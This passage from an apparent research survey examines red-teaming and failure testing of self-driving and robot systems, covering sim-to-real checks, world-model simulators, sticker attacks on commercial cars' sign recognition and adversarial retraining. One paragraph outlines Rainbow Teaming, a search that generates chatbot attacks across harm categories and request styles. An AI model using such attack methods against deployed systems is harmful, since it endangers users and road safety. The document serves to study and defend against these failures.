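Perception failures are the easiest to demonstrate, because the simulator records where every object is and testers can compare that with what the system detected. Testers can also corrupt the sensor data on purpose. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds faults to Apollo's cameras and lidar (a laser distance sensor) and searches for those that lead to safety violations. If the car drives the same scenario safely with working sensors, the fault probably caused the violation.

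To check prediction, testers compare the path the system predicted for a vehicle with the path the vehicle took. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a real prediction bug in Apollo. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to pass, because it wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in its way. The fault was in a function that filters predicted paths, within a module of more than 29,000 lines. The Apollo project has since fixed it.

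A planning failure is harder to establish, because testers have to show that the system had good information and still planned badly. They can change one detail of a scenario at a time and see when the failure appears. *Txt2Sce* (2025) used this approach and found that Autoware's software crashed before the car moved if the car started in the opposite lane. The cause was a mismatch between the path numbers in two of its planning modules.

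The strongest evidence for a suspected cause comes from changing the code and rerunning the scenario, as Kim and colleagues did for four of their causes. Their explanations for the other 11 rely on manual analysis. A fix that passes the rerun may still fail in scenarios that weren't tested. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to generate variants of known Autoware failures with the same root cause, which could test a patch more rigorously.

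Other crashes come from the interaction between vehicles, with no single module obviously at fault. Replaying the crash with a careful driver, or comparing runs with and without an adversary, can show that the system should have done better, but not which part to change. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the comparison revealed different failures in two systems, UniAD and VAD, but not what to correct in either. Both drove safely through a scene until the other vehicle became adversarial. UniAD then began to swerve but still crashed, while VAD made no attempt to avoid the collision.

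## Whether failures found in simulation occur in the physical world

A simulator can raise false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in the physical world, and it can miss failures that would happen there.

A developer who acts on a false alarm may retrain a policy to fix a problem it never had, which wastes time and can make the policy worse at ordinary tasks. The developer may also reject the better of two policies. A missed failure is usually more dangerous, because the robot goes into use with the weakness and a clean test record that makes people trust it more.

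Testers repeat simulated failures on real hardware to measure false alarms. They also have to repeat runs that went well in simulation to measure missed failures, but many studies leave this out. Goel et al. (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched in simulation for object shapes that a robot arm would handle badly, then tried such shapes on a real arm. The success rate fell from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Shi and colleagues confirmed an attack on a real walking robot, and Srikanth and colleagues tested their search on a real arm. These results show that some simulated failures also occur on real robots, but not how many real failures the simulator missed.

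### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind predict failures without simulating the robot's movements at all. Their method, RoboART, estimates how often a policy will succeed under a changed condition, such as blue light, from how unfamiliar that condition looks to the policy:

1. An image editor changes 100 photographs from the start of ordinary runs so that they show the new condition. It makes four versions of each, and a second model picks the best one or discards them all.
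2. The policy's own network turns each edited photograph into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the policy uses to choose its movements.
3. A program finds the k ordinary photographs with the most similar embeddings and averages their distances from the edited one. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. The average is the anomaly score, s.
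4. The program flags the photograph as an anomaly if s is above a threshold, τ.

The anomaly rate for a condition f is then

α_f = (number of edited photographs with s > τ) / (number of edited photographs),

and the predicted success rate is 1 − α_f.

If the policy succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, the researchers set the threshold τ so that the program flags about 35% of photographs taken in those conditions. If the program then flags 90 of 100 photographs with a blue table, they predict a 10% success rate with that table. This assumes that failures become more common at the same rate as anomalies, which may not be true, so the predictions need to be checked on a physical robot.

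Majumdar and colleagues made that check with more than 500 runs on a real robot arm that grasped objects. They ran each of two policies at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. One policy combined a learned controller with a conventional motion planner, and the other was entirely learned.

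The predicted success rate differed from the measured one by an average of 0.10 for the combined policy and 0.19 for the learned one. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively, where 1 would mean that the method had put all twelve conditions in the right order.

The researchers describe an error of 0.19 as roughly what noise would produce with about 20 runs per condition, which seems to overstate the effect of noise. If a policy succeeds half the time, the success rate measured in 20 runs will be off by about 0.09 on average, and by less if the true rate is close to zero or one. Noise could therefore explain most of the error for the combined policy but only about half of the error for the other policy.

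The method correctly predicted that the new table height would harm the combined policy much more than a nearby person would. In real trials, the new height cut the success rate to about 10%. However, the researchers made the edited photographs by recolouring the mat on the table and zooming in, so the photographs did not really show a table at a different height. The prediction was useful, but it did not explain why the arm would fail.

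RoboART will also miss any failure that has no visible cause. For example, an object that is heavier than usual looks the same in a photograph, so the anomaly rate does not change. A strange but harmless sight can cause a false alarm. More realistic editing might not help much. Predictions based on real photographs of the twelve conditions, instead of edited ones, had average errors of 0.20 and 0.21, but they were noisier because there were only about 20 real photographs per condition.

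### What the new training data achieved

Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to decide which conditions to collect more training data in. For the combined policy, the three worst predicted conditions were blue light, a blue table and the new table height. They spent about an hour in each condition, recording about 100 demonstrations on the real robot, and fine-tuned the policy on 80% old data and 20% new.

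In those three conditions, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often as before. It also succeeded two to five times as often with lights and tables of other colours, which the new data did not cover. It improved in ordinary conditions too.

These are large gains, although multiples look more impressive when the starting success rate is low. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time can improve sevenfold, but one that succeeds 65% of the time cannot double its success rate.

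The experiment shows that adding about 300 demonstrations from difficult conditions to more than 3,000 old ones can repair much of a weakness on a real robot. It does not show how much of the gain came from using RoboART to choose those conditions, because the paper reports no comparison with a second copy of the policy fine-tuned for just as long on 300 demonstrations from conditions chosen some other way.

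Some of the gain probably depended on the new conditions, since more practice at the old table height is unlikely to teach a robot to work at a new one. The improvement with other colours is harder to explain. Demonstrations in blue light may have taught the policy to rely less on colour, but any extra variety, or further training on the old data, might have had the same effect.

Research on object shapes comes closer to the missing comparison. In *red and blue teaming for robust manipulation under geometric robustness*, a grasping network trained on both original and deliberately difficult shapes outperformed one fine-tuned only on the originals when tested on new objects, by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real robot. These are best cases, but they suggest that training on difficult shapes can help more than extra training on ordinary ones.

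### Simulators that generate video

A photograph shows only the start of a run, but Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a way to generate the rest. The simulator is a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will record after a given movement. The team built it by fine-tuning Veo 2, a video generator, on recordings of robots. The policy uses the generated video to choose the robot's next movements, and the simulator then generates the video that follows from them, so the test is closed-loop.

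The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 runs on a real two-armed robot. In familiar conditions, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones, so it produced more false alarms than missed failures. This does little harm when a developer is choosing the best version, but it matters for deciding whether that version is good enough to use.

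The team also edited the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the policy that did best in familiar conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because there were only four kinds of change to compare. The simulator made only small mistakes about which changes were worst, with a ranking error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure takes each condition, finds the largest real difference in success between it and any other condition that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and then averages those differences.

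None of these figures is an agreement rate for individual runs, and the paper does not give one.

For red teaming, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same things when the team recreated these scenes with props. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real dangers, but the paper does not report how many predicted dangers the team tried to recreate or how many real ones the simulator missed. The generated videos also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

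Newer world models can closely match average success rates in real runs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares a world model's predictions for six policies with 540 real runs and reports a correlation of 0.983 and a ranking error of 0.002. The test was easier in one respect, because the model received the movements each policy had made in the real run, so the policy never had to react to generated images.

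A simulation can match a real robot's average success rate and still be seriously wrong about how the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth, but the world model showed it reaching for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, yet a developer who saw only the generated one would try to fix the robot's choice of target instead of its grip.

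The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less successful. On a set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the size of the change. This is a serious weakness for red teaming, which depends on finding the point where a policy starts to fail.

One likely cause is that world models learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations. They gave it sequences of movements that had failed when a real arm tried to pick up and place a cup, and 27 of its 30 predictions looked more like success than failure. They then altered successful movements and ran them to see which ones failed. Two models trained on the results made the same mistake in 10 and 12 of 30 predictions.

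Reducing one type of error can increase the other. In one group of simulated tasks, the same kind of training cut the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful runs that it rated as likely failures rose from 31% to 38%. In another group, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures, so a red team would learn almost nothing from its ratings.

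The direction of the error also varies between models. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline world model that showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The baseline in *PrimeSim* (2026) underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Both comparisons used a conventional simulator as the reference, so the errors could be larger or smaller when measured against real robots.

### From a simulated junction to a test track

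*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeated both safe runs and failures from simulation on a test track in California. The simulation used a detailed digital copy of the track, where a car turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The car used Apollo 3.5, the same version of Baidu's driving system that AV-Fuzzer tested.

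The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe.

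| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 5 (100%) |

In one of the five confirmed failures, the car hit the dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. The only failure not found in simulation was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

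Both simulated failures happened on the track at least once, so the three unsafe tests that ended safely were not simple false alarms. One of the failures produced minimum distances of 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres in four attempts, so a developer who had tried it only once could easily have dismissed a real weakness.

Some of the variation came from the equipment. A person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and the car did not always start from the same place. The researchers also reran the simulation with the timings recorded on the track. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Five runs of the same simulation also gave slightly different paths.

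The simulator and the track agreed on 14 of 15 safe runs (93.3%), but the simulator may still have missed as many failures as it found, because it produced far more safe results than unsafe ones. If 62.5% of the unsafe tests are real failures, those failures make up about 1.25% of all the tests. The simulator would have missed about as many if only 1.3% of the safe tests would fail on the track, and fifteen runs are far too few to rule that out. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and doing around 25 runs took them another half day, which explains why such checks are usually small.

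### The same test in different simulators

Repeating a test in a second simulator is much cheaper than repeating it on a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this with a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and made the scene as simple as they could, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. A search in each simulator produced 400 dangerous situations, and the researchers then ran every test in the other simulator. They counted a result as unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian.

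| Search done in | Repeated in | Unsafe results that stayed unsafe | Safe results that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

A team that used only PreScan would have reported 229 failures, but 151 of them (about two-thirds) disappeared in the other simulator. In 106 of those 151, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still did, but the system detected the pedestrian. Differences in how the simulators move people and vehicles therefore mattered more than differences in how they render them.

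The only pattern the researchers found in both simulators was that the system failed every test at 72 km/h or more. They had no physical test to show which simulator was right where the two disagreed. At least one must often have been wrong, but some of the failures that appeared in only one simulator might still happen on a road.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tried to avoid the problem by searching for failures in two simulators at once. They tested three lane-keeping systems and favoured roads on which both simulators produced similar results. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search did not use, and counted a failure as confirmed only if it happened every time.

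On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator passed this test, compared with 70% of those found by searching in two. The rate varied widely. With one pair of simulators, 99% of failures recurred in the third simulator for one lane-keeping system, but only 25% for another.

Agreement between simulators makes a failure more believable, but simulators can share mistakes. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two general simulators to predict what would happen in a third, a more exact digital copy of a small physical car. Two of the three use the same game engine, which could give them the same mistakes. The study tested its predictions against the digital copy, not the car.

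### Attacks on traffic signs in commercial cars

A similar gap exists between research models and commercial products. Researchers have repeatedly shown that stickers on a traffic sign can stop a neural network from detecting it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these attacks work on cars that people can buy.

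The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and reproduced three published attacks, using publicly available networks to design the stickers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. Two versions of each attack gave 30 combinations of car, sign type and attack, and the researchers tried each one three times.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks moved from one research model to another. Both successful combinations hid stop signs from the same car, and both worked in all three attempts. The other three cars resisted every attack, so the 6.67% average reflects a reliable weakness in one car.

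The researchers suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. After a sign had been in view for one to three seconds, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute and dropped it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently of the others, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one detection is enough. Under the same assumptions, an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers did not test this second kind of attack on the cars.

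However, memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car that the attacks fooled remembered signs, and the only car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. Differences between the cars' networks and the research models probably matter too.

The test conditions may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed, the car has more than 20 seconds to detect the sign. At 25 mph it would have less than five, so the attack would have to work for less time.

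The tests measured whether the car displayed the stop sign to its driver. An attentive driver would still see the sign despite the stickers. The danger is greater for a car that uses the same detection to decide when to brake, but the tests did not measure braking.

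## Experiments that retrain robots on the failures found

Fine-tuning a robot on the failures that a red team found usually makes it better at handling those failures. To find out whether it has become harder to break, some researchers hold back part of the failures from training and test the retrained policy on them. A few attack the retrained policy again. Researchers also need a control, such as a copy of the policy trained for just as long on something else, because extra training of any kind can improve a robot.

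### Toppling a walking robot

In 2024 Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich attacked a walking robot's controller, retrained it on the failures, and attacked it again. They began in simulation with a simple controller and four standard push tests: a steady push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a single 0.2-second push. No push exceeded 100 newtons along either axis. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, that is good evidence that random pushes of these kinds topple it less than about 0.3% of the time.

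One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics then had five minutes each to knock the simulated robot over with a joystick. They could also interfere with its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded. A learned adversary, limited to pushes of the same strength as in the standard tests, toppled the robot every time.

The adversary is a neural network trained by trial and error. It loses reward for every moment the robot stays up, and gains a little when the robot tilts, shakes or strains its joints. Another penalty keeps the attack smooth, because without it the adversary tends to switch between full force in opposite directions, which real disturbances rarely do.

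The simple controller had not been trained against random pushes, so the researchers next tested a much stronger controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground spaces. The adversary could now combine false readings of the robot's tilt, awkward velocity commands and pushes of up to 15 newtons on the feet. None of these toppled the robot alone, but any two together did.

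On the real robot, the researchers used only false tilt readings and commands. The robot stayed up in both simulation and the laboratory with tilt errors of up to 2 degrees, but lost its balance in both with errors of up to 3 degrees. The researchers stopped that laboratory run early to protect the hardware. During an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, but the experiment does not show how often such errors would occur in a sequence this damaging.

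### The re-attack on the repaired controller

Shi and colleagues continued training the stronger controller in simulation to repair it. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary and otherwise faced the usual random disturbances. They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller and raised the limit on tilt errors to 5 degrees. The new attacks failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also disturbed the robot.

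The repair had almost no effect on ordinary walking. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following a commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

This is strong evidence that the repair worked, but a re-attack can also fail because the adversary is weak. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded an adversary for lowering the controller's own score, a common choice. That adversary made the robot follow commands badly but never made it fall, although their usual adversary could. The re-attacks on the repaired controller are more convincing because they used the method that had beaten the original. Even so, the researchers say they cannot guarantee that they will find every weakness.

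Their simpler experiments show how a search can miss a weakness. In the demonstration with an adversary confined to one side, the repaired controller failed when pushed from the other side. They also trained a controller with random pushes from roughly the front and back only, which left it weak on both sides. The first adversary found the weakness on just one side, and fine-tuning fixed that side but left the other vulnerable. A second adversary then found the remaining weakness, and a second round of fine-tuning strengthened both sides. The robot's left and right sides are nearly the same, so an engineer would probably have guessed the second weakness from the first, but the network did not generalise from one side to the other.

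Attacking a controller again after retraining can also measure partial improvement. The researchers trained a separate adversary against each of three versions of a controller, then reduced the force the adversary could apply until that version survived. The version trained with random pushes withstood more force than the one trained without them, and the version fine-tuned against an adversary withstood the most.

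### How much comes from extra practice

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) compared further training with and without an adversary on three simulated robots. The ETH team could not make this comparison because it did not train a second copy of the strong controller for just as long without the adversary. The 2025 study simulated faulty motors by making each joint act more strongly or weakly than the controller commanded, by up to 30% for two of the robots and 50% for the third. One copy of each controller then trained without faults, another with random faults, and a third with faults found by a search for the most harmful ones.

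The table shows how the controllers performed with newly generated harmful faults. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random and 100 matches an expert.

| Simulated robot | Before fine-tuning | No faults in training | Random faults | Harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant (four legs) | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

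Training on harmful faults worked best for every robot, but much of the gain did not require searching for them. Training on random faults produced 63% of the improvement for Hopper, 92% for HalfCheetah and 69% for Ant. Practice without any faults produced almost half of Ant's improvement and two-thirds of HalfCheetah's. These controllers had learned only from fixed recordings, so they probably had more to gain from practice than a controller like the ETH team's, which had already trained by trial and error.

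In tests with random faults, the controllers trained on random faults did best for all three robots. A robot whose motors will mostly face ordinary wear might therefore gain more from training on random faults than on the worst ones.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, also used a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, to compare a walking controller trained against an attacker with one trained on random disturbances of the same kinds and sizes. They trained the attacker and its opposing controller in turns. The attacker received a small penalty for each intervention, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase.

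The team then tested each controller on the robot over five kinds of real terrain, 20 times each. The controller trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against the attacker succeeded in 90. The largest gain was on stairs, where the success rate rose from 45% to 85%. Nobody had searched for terrain on which the first controller would fail, so this test comes closer than most to measuring ordinary use. It is less clear that training against the attacker caused all of the improvement, because the second controller started from an already trained network and the researchers do not state whether both had the same total amount of training.

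### Retraining on misshapen plugs

Goel et al. searched for awkward object shapes for tasks that included pushing a USB plug into a socket. A program moves a few points on the surface of a simulated plug, adjusts the rest of the surface to match, and measures how often the policy can still insert it. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and alters them again, for ten rounds of ten shapes.

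They then fine-tuned two copies of the policy, each on the original plug and one of two bad shapes. In simulation, success rose from 25% to 87.8% on one shape and from 45% to 93.8% on the other. They also 3D-printed both bad shapes and tried each one 40 times on a real arm, where success rose from 22.5% to 90% and from 55% to 82.5% without further training.

These large improvements carried over to the physical world, but each policy was tested only on the original plug and the misshapen one it was trained on. Goel et al. conclude that their method improves robustness without overfitting. Supporting that conclusion would require testing the policies on other misshapen plugs, as the earlier work on grasping did with new objects. An even harder test would be to rerun the search on the retrained policies, looking for a third shape that makes them fail.

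In simulation, their claim that the repair preserved performance on the original plug holds for only one of the two policies. The other policy's success rate fell from 96% to 87.5%, a drop probably too large to be chance over 128 trials. On the real arm, its success rate with the original plug fell from 90% to 85%, a difference of two trials in 40.

### How quality diversity search works

A policy trained on one bad shape may learn little about others, so some researchers use quality diversity search to collect failures from many categories. Formally, if f(x) is the quality of a test x and d(x) is its category, the search tries to solve

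max f(x) subject to d(x) = z, for every category z.

A widely used version, MAP-Elites, stores its results in a grid called an archive:

1. The program fills some of the cells with starting examples.
2. It picks an example from the archive and changes it.
3. It runs the new example and works out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, or the new example scores higher than the one already there, the new example takes the place.
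5. The program returns to step 2.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searched for attacks on chatbots using a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request. It built new attacks from earlier ones, because an example from one cell of the grid often leads to a good one in another. A version of the search that ignored earlier finds did worse.

Like types of collision, categories of instruction style may not match the causes of failure. An archive sorted by style can hold the same failure mode twice, once under slang and once under technical language. If two different failure modes both occur with slang, the archive can also keep only one of them.

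### Retraining on difficult instructions

Srikanth and colleagues applied the method to robot instructions in March 2026. Their program, Q-DIG, has an archive of eight styles, including slang, rare words, needless adverbs and unnecessary step-by-step directions. GPT-4o sees a picture of the scene and rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style. The robot tries the result several times in simulation, and the program scores it as

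J = p(1 − p),

where p is the share of successful runs. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. This discourages instructions that no longer describe the task, since a robot will nearly always fail those. But it also discards reasonable instructions that the robot never manages to follow, which may be the ones that most need repair.

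For fine-tuning, the team used the existing 50 demonstrations of each task and attached new instructions to some of them. The training data therefore paired the same movements with nine wordings, including the original.

The experiment compared three sources of new instructions: Q-DIG, the earlier Embodied Red Teaming method (ERT), and plain paraphrases from GPT-4o. Each source supplied ten instructions per task, eight for training and two held out. The table gives success rates in percent on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. Each average covers the original instruction and all six held-out ones.

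| Policy | Instructions tested | Before | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on ERT | Trained on Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original | 97.4 | 62.2 | 94.6 | 93.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Average | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | Original | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| π0.5 | Average | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Original | 77.0 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 64.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Average | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

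Retraining π0.5 on paraphrases worked as well as retraining it on either set of adversarial instructions. Extra variety in the wording seems to have been enough, without a search for adversarial instructions.

The OpenVLA-OFT results appear to show the opposite, because training on paraphrases lowered its average from 76.9% to 55.8%. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to irrelevant quirks of the paraphrases. But in that case it should still follow other paraphrases well, and its success on those fell from 90.3% to 63.4%. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, the same kind of policy did best when trained on paraphrases. Its success on unseen adversarial instructions rose from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 54.3% for ERT and 52.2% for Q-DIG. A training run that went wrong could plausibly explain the drop, and repeating the training with different random seeds would help to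 test this.

Retraining on instructions found by one search method did not always help with instructions found by another. Training OpenVLA-OFT on Q-DIG instructions raised its success on held-out Q-DIG instructions from 63.9% to 88.9%, but on held-out ERT instructions only from 66.2% to 66.9%. Training on ERT instructions helped with both. This is surprising because Q-DIG's instructions covered 97% of the eight styles, while ERT's covered only 33%.

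GR00T gained the most from Q-DIG on average. Its average success on the six held-out instructions rose from about 27% to 47%, but its success on the original instructions fell by 12 points. If future requests were a mixture of the two, the retrained model would succeed more often overall as long as less than about 62% of requests used the original wording.

Participants in a 40-person survey ranked Q-DIG's instructions as more human-like than those from the other two sources. They also wrote their own instructions for the robot, which would have been a more realistic test of the retrained policies, but the published success rates do not include them.

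The team also retrained a policy for a real arm that had to push a Coke can. Its successes in ten tries rose from zero to seven with one unseen instruction and from eight to nine with another. The comparison policy had learned from demonstrations with only the original wording, so the added instructions probably explain the first gain, but the second is too small to mean much.

### Retraining on difficult scenes

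Some of the same researchers later studied changes to the robot's surroundings. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Q-DEG, which keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the background and reflections. If a change makes the instruction's description of the scene false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a program makes the smallest correction that makes the description true again.

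The robot tries each scene four times. Q-DEG's estimated failure rate, F, is

- F = 0 if all four runs fail,
- F = 1 − (successes / 4) otherwise.

The first rule drops scenes that may be impossible and ensures that every scene kept for training has at least one success to learn from. But it also drops many solvable scenes. If a robot succeeds in a scene one time in five, all four runs will fail about 41% of the time, and the search will then score the scene as if it were easy.

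Q-DEG groups scenes without anyone having to name the categories. It records the policy's internal activity at the start of a run and compresses it to two numbers, which assign the scene to a cell in a 100-by-100 grid. Scenes that produce similar activity should therefore land near each other. The two numbers preserve only about half of the variation in the activity, so some distinctions are lost.

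Each cell also has a threshold, t, which starts at zero. The search receives a reward of F − t, less a penalty if the scene needed correction. If F is higher than the threshold, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards F. The first scene in a cell that fails three times out of four earns 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. A second such scene earns 0.675, and the reward keeps falling with each similar find, which pushes the search elsewhere.

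Zhao and colleagues repair the policy by training it on its own successes, a method called self-imitation. They keep the shortest successful run from each difficult scene and add 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting. The method requires no new demonstrations, but it can only reinforce behaviour the policy already produces occasionally.

They compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the standard scene and with a search that maximised failures without seeking variety. Each method could use 3,200 simulated runs, and they held back 20% of the finds for testing. The table gives success rates in percent.

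| Policy | Scenes tested | Before | Trained on random scenes | Trained on failure-only search | Trained on Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Ordinary | 96.80 | 68.60 | 82.60 | 89.60 |
| π0-FAST | Held-out Q-DEG | 54.83 | 51.28 | 36.89 | 56.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary | 96.20 | 94.80 | 86.70 | 93.80 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Held-out Q-DEG | 47.19 | 50.77 | 55.61 | 69.13 |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
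| π0.5 | Held-out Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |

The two controls show that extra training alone does not explain all of π0.5's 44-point gain. But training on the failure-only search's finds raised success on the same scenes to 70.45%, so the search for variety accounts for roughly 11 of those points. On the failure-only search's own held-out scenes, training on Q-DEG's finds raised π0.5's success rate from 54.98% to only 58.00%, while training on the failure-only search's finds raised it to 69.17%.

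For π0-FAST, training on Q-DEG scenes barely helped with other Q-DEG scenes, although it raised success on random scenes from 29.15% to 48.73%. The policy also lost 7 points on ordinary tasks, compared with 2 or 3 for the other two policies. One possible reason for the small gain on Q-DEG scenes is that some of its successes in difficult scenes were lucky, and copying a lucky run may teach a policy little about the scene.

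The search's measurements are also noisy because each scene was run only four times. A scene counted as difficult only if the robot failed at least one of those runs, so its recorded success rate was at most 75%. Yet the original π0.5 succeeded 77.38% of the time in the held-out random scenes, so some of them had probably been counted as difficult because of one unlucky run.

Drawing scenes evenly from the whole permitted range worked badly for the weaker policies. After 3,200 runs, this method had produced no scenes in which π0-FAST failed only some of the time, and about 29 in which OpenVLA-OFT did. Most of the scenes were so unusual that the robot always failed, so self-imitation had few or no successful runs to copy.

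The team also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to reach for a bowl, running 20 trials of each policy on two tasks. This test had a better control than the simulated ones because the original policy got an equal amount of extra training on its old demonstrations. The policy trained on Q-DEG scenes reached the correct bowl more reliably than the others, which often moved to the same wrong places.

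### Held-out failures and re-attacks

| Study | Tests after retraining | Controls | New search against the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | New adversaries; ordinary walking | The earlier controller | Yes |
| Ayabe and colleagues | New motor faults; normal walking | Training with no faults or random faults | Unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues (humanoid) | Attacks; real terrain | Training with random disturbances | Unclear |
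| Goel et al. | The shapes used in training; the original plug | The earlier policy | No |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Held-out instructions; the original wording | Training on paraphrases | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Held-out scenes; ordinary tasks | Random scenes; failure-only search | No |

Two entries are unclear because the researchers do not say which version of the controller their final attacks were designed to beat, and an attack designed for an earlier version is a weaker test.

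Testing a retrained policy on held-out failures shows whether the repair extends beyond the exact examples used in training. But those failures come from a search for the old policy's weaknesses, so they will expose a new weakness created by retraining only by luck. Tests on ordinary tasks will probably miss it too if it is rare.

In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained one simulated humanoid to stop another from reaching a finish line. The adversary learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position instead of blocking. The other robot, which could sense where its opponent's limbs were, lost 86% of the time. When it could no longer sense the adversary's position, it won 99% of the time.

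Fine-tuning protected the robot against this adversary, so repeating only the old attack would have made the repair look successful. But when Gleave and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned robot again, they found a new adversary that beat it by physically getting in its way. They still saw some promise in fine-tuning, because the new adversary relied on physical contact instead of a strange posture, and they suggested that repeated rounds might protect against a range of adversaries.

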